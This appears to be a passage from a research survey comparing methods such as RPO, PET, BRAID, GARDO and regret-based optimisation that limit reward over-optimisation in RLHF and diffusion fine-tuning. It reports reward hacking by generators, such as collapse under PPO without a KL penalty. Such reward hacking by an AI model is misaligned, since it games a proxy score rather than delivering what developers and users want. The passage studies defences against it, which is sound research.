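The worked example shows why the supervised term matters. Annotators preferred B to A, and if both were equally likely at the start, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(\pi(A)/\pi(B))^{\lambda}\big)$. This is zero whenever the generator never produces A and sometimes produces B, regardless of how often it produces C. A generator that splits its output evenly between B and C therefore has the same DPO loss as one that always produces B. With $-\log\pi(B)$ added, the loss is lowest when the generator always produces B.

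Liu and colleagues proved that the resulting generator falls short of any competitor by at most an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. This bound grows with the square of a *coverage coefficient*, which is the largest ratio, over all reward functions the model could represent, of a function's error on the competitor's responses to its error on the labelled pairs. A competitor that always produces C has an infinite coefficient, since a reward function can be right about A and B and wrong about C. The data therefore need to cover the responses of a good generator, but not those of every possible generator.

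The guarantee assumes that some setting of the reward model reproduces the true reward exactly, an assumption that Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama reject in their argument about distribution shift. Its constants are also so large that, with rewards between 0 and 5 and a coverage coefficient of 1, the bound improves on the trivial limit of 5 only after about 30 million comparisons.

The gains were modest. On 150 test prompts for each of two 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% and 54% of the time, which is within sampling error of a tie. RPO also scored slightly higher on two chat benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where it scored 7.38 out of 10 against DPO's 7.28. During DPO training, the preferred responses became much less likely, and RPO limited this decline. This is only limited evidence that RPO reduces over-optimisation, because its supervised term directly trains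 the generator to make those responses likely. Rashidinejad and Tian proved that combining DPO with a supervised term can still damage a generator whose good outputs lost preference comparisons by chance.

### Rejection sampling in place of a generator

PET, the method that Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, is both alternating and conservative. It fine-tunes a finished reward model to make it pessimistic, and developers then train the generator on the result. Its objective is

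$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{ref}}[r(x,y)]\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(r),$$

with no KL penalty. Rejection sampling plays the generator's part:

1. Take a batch of prompts with their labelled comparisons.
2. For each prompt, sample *n* responses from a frozen language model and select the one that the current reward model scores highest. Most runs used $n = 64$.
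3. Sample a reference response from the same language model, at a lower temperature, which makes the choice of words less random.
4. Update the reward model to shrink the gap between the selected response's score and the reference's, while keeping the preference loss low.
5. Repeat with the updated reward model, which may now select different responses.

The second step solves the inner maximisation exactly, because no way of using a reward model to choose from the *n* samples gives a higher score under $r$ than choosing by $r$ itself. PET therefore adjusts only one network, which avoids the cycling that can occur when two networks are each updated in response to the other.

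In the worked example, suppose half the reference responses are A and half are B. Rejection sampling first selects C, and the updates lower C's score until B overtakes it. PET then selects B and starts to lower its score too, but the preference loss counteracts this. With $\beta = 10$, the value Xu and colleagues used, the two effects balance when B scores 2.9 points above A. With $\beta = 1$, they would balance when A and B score the same, and the reward model would no longer reflect the annotators' preference.

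Apart from its KL constraint, *Adversarial Preference Optimization* has an objective of almost the same form as PET's. The main difference is the reference response that the generator has to beat. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* uses a golden answer from GPT-4, which adds new information about quality. PET uses a response from an ordinary language model, which may be worse than the selected response. PET therefore lowers the rewards of good and bad selections alike and relies on the old comparisons to protect the good ones.

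Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the best of *n* summaries to one written by a person.

| Reward model | *n* = 16 | *n* = 32 | *n* = 64 | *n* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

At 64 samples, the win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. But the ordinary reward model shows no sign of over-optimisation here, since its win rate never fell as *n* increased. PET's lead was also largest at 16 samples, where optimisation is weakest. The fine-tuning seems to have made the reward model better at ranking summaries in general, which isn't quite the benefit the theory describes.

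The PPO runs are a better test of reward hacking. Without a KL penalty, a generator trained on the ordinary reward model won only 7.2% of comparisons, far below the 25.6% it started from. With PET's reward model it won 40.8%, at a KL divergence of 114 nats, so pessimism clearly prevented the collapse. But the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, at 9.2 nats, so on this task PET replaced the penalty without doing noticeably better. Using both was worse, at 36.0%. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was available, PET scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

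The theorem for PET resembles that of Liu and colleagues. It guarantees results close to those of any rejection-sampling generator covered by the data, without the earlier theorem's term that grew with that generator's KL divergence. PET's theorem does not apply to the PPO runs. Selecting the best of 64 samples gives a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats from the frozen model, so PET had corrected the reward model only on outputs much closer to the frozen model than those PPO later produced. There is no explanation for why the scores remained usable at 114 nats, and a larger generator might produce exploits that never appear in 64 samples from the frozen model.

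### Designing DNA and RNA from old measurements

In biology, a new label can mean a laboratory experiment, which makes a fixed dataset much harder to avoid. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) designed BRAID for this situation in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. BRAID starts with a diffusion model trained on valid sequences and fine-tunes it towards the distribution

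$$p(x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x)-\hat g(x)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the starting distribution, $\hat r$ the predicted reward, $\hat g$ a bound on the prediction's error and $\alpha$ the strength of a KL penalty. If the bound is right, the true reward is never below $\hat r - \hat g$. One version of BRAID computes $\hat g$ from how well the measured sequences cover a new one in the reward model's features. Another trains several reward models on resampled data and uses the lowest score.

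BRAID needs both the KL penalty and the error bound. The KL penalty keeps the generator from producing sequences that no cell could use, but many valid sequences are unlike any that a laboratory has measured, and only the error bound lowers their scores. The error bound contains no information from the pretrained model about which sequences are valid.

The experiments used about 700,000 measured DNA enhancers, which regulate gene activity, and 300,000 short RNA sequences. To test whether BRAID could improve on its data, Uehara and colleagues hid the top 5% of the enhancers and the top 40% of the RNA sequences. They then scored the new designs with a network trained on a separate part of the measurements. Both versions of BRAID outperformed a baseline that used reinforcement learning with the same KL penalty but no error bound. Both also outperformed the baseline when the researchers fine-tuned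 Stable Diffusion to make attractive pictures. In that experiment, the baseline's learned reward rose quickly while its pictures drifted away from the prompts.

The team used a limited number of queries to the true reward to choose settings such as the strength of the penalties, so the method did use some outside information. An evaluation that measures only activity can also miss other faults. In newer DNA experiments, *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) found that strong reinforcement-learning methods reached high target rewards, but sequence diversity and a separate classifier's estimate of biological validity both fell.

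### Penalising only the doubtful images

A uniform KL penalty also holds back outputs that the reward model scores correctly. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *GARDO*, which applies the penalty to about 10% of the images in each batch. To choose these images, GARDO ranks the batch separately by the training reward and by two other reward models, Aesthetic and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% on average under the other two gets a doubt score of 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3), and the images with the highest doubt scores receive the penalty.

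GARDO also periodically resets the penalty's reference point to the current generator and gives extra credit to good images that differ from others for the same prompt. He and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on two rewards, one for composing objects correctly (GenEval) and one for legible text.

| Training reward | Method | Training reward score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
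| GenEval | Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| | No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| | Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| Text | Before training | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| | No KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| | Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

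GARDO matched or nearly matched the training reward of the runs without a penalty and kept most of the image quality that those runs lost. The uniform penalty still gave the best PickScore and HPSv3 results on both tasks, and on GenEval, GARDO's HPSv3 score ended below the starting model's. Without the credit for variety, that score was only 8.61, so the selective penalty and the resets accounted for only part of the recovery. The gains on Aesthetic and ImageReward are weak evidence because GARDO uses those two models to choose which images to penalise.

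A counting test shows most clearly how a uniform penalty can limit a generator's improvement. He et al. trained on prompts asking for up to nine objects, then tested on prompts asking for ten. The starting model succeeded 1% of the time. After training, the success rate was 9% with a uniform penalty at GARDO's coefficient, 28% with no penalty, and 38% with GARDO.

GARDO depends on having suitable auxiliary reward models and, like any ensemble, can't detect an exploit that all its reward models overrate.

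### A KL penalty against an adversarial reward

Mao and colleagues compared a KL penalty with their alternating method. SD3 reached a PickScore of 21.84 with the penalty and 22.78 with the adversarial reward. The penalty's gain was only 13% as large. For text accuracy, where neither method retrained a reward model, the scores were 0.80 with the penalty and 0.91 with their method.

A higher PickScore doesn't show that the adversarial version hacked the reward less. PickScore was the training reward, and the version with neither defence scored highest, although judges preferred the adversarial version's images. The low score under the KL penalty shows that the penalty restricted optimisation, as intended.

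Evidence on hacking would have to come from human judges, but the published human comparisons don't include the KL version. Mao and colleagues say its images looked worse and show examples, but they report only one result for the penalty. In He and colleagues' experiments, a uniform penalty allowed 56% of the possible gain on GenEval and 80% on text, with image quality at or above the starting level. A fairer test would be to train SD3 at several penalty strengths and have people compare images from versions with similar PickScores.

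### The price of caution

A pessimistic objective can reduce performance by more than the reward errors it prevents. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained generators against the worst reward within a set distance of the learned one. This method's best gold score was 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. Their alternative, which reached 1.43, considers the same set of rewards but minimises *regret*, the gap between the generator and the best one for whichever reward is true.

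The two objectives give different results in the worked example if the scores of 1, 2 and 3 may be wrong by up to 2 points in total. Maximising the worst-case reward splits the generator evenly between B and C. Minimising the worst-case regret gives C 75% and B 25%, because avoiding C would be a serious mistake if its high score were right. With C's true quality at 0, the even split does better, averaging 1.0 against 0.5. If it were 3, the regret method would do better, averaging 2.75 against 2.5. C's true quality can't be determined from the old comparisons.

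Alternation with new labels can raise the score of a good output that the data never covered, because even a single new comparison can provide evidence about it. A conservative method can do so only where its reward model extrapolates correctly, which it sometimes does. Uehara and colleagues show that a new sequence can count as covered if it combines features whose effects the measurements already reveal. It is much less clear which features those would be for open-ended writing.

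A conservative objective is the better choice when new judgements are unavailable or very slow, as in BRAID's setting, or when the harm from one bad output would outweigh the benefit of many slightly better ones. It also suits short training runs, in which the generator stays near its data and labels would arrive too late to help. New labels are worth collecting when training is long, the best outputs probably look unlike the old ones, and annotators can recognise them. Reference examples cost less per round but stop being a reliable correction once the generator matches them.

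The two approaches also work together, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding their method to iterated preference collection. A moderate penalty would limit the damage from reward hacking until the next labels arrive. If the penalty is too strong, the generator never produces C, so annotators never judge it. Developers could avoid this by taking samples for labelling from a less conservative source than the generator they release. PET's selection step already finds high-scoring responses, and sending some to annotators would show which of those deserved their scores.
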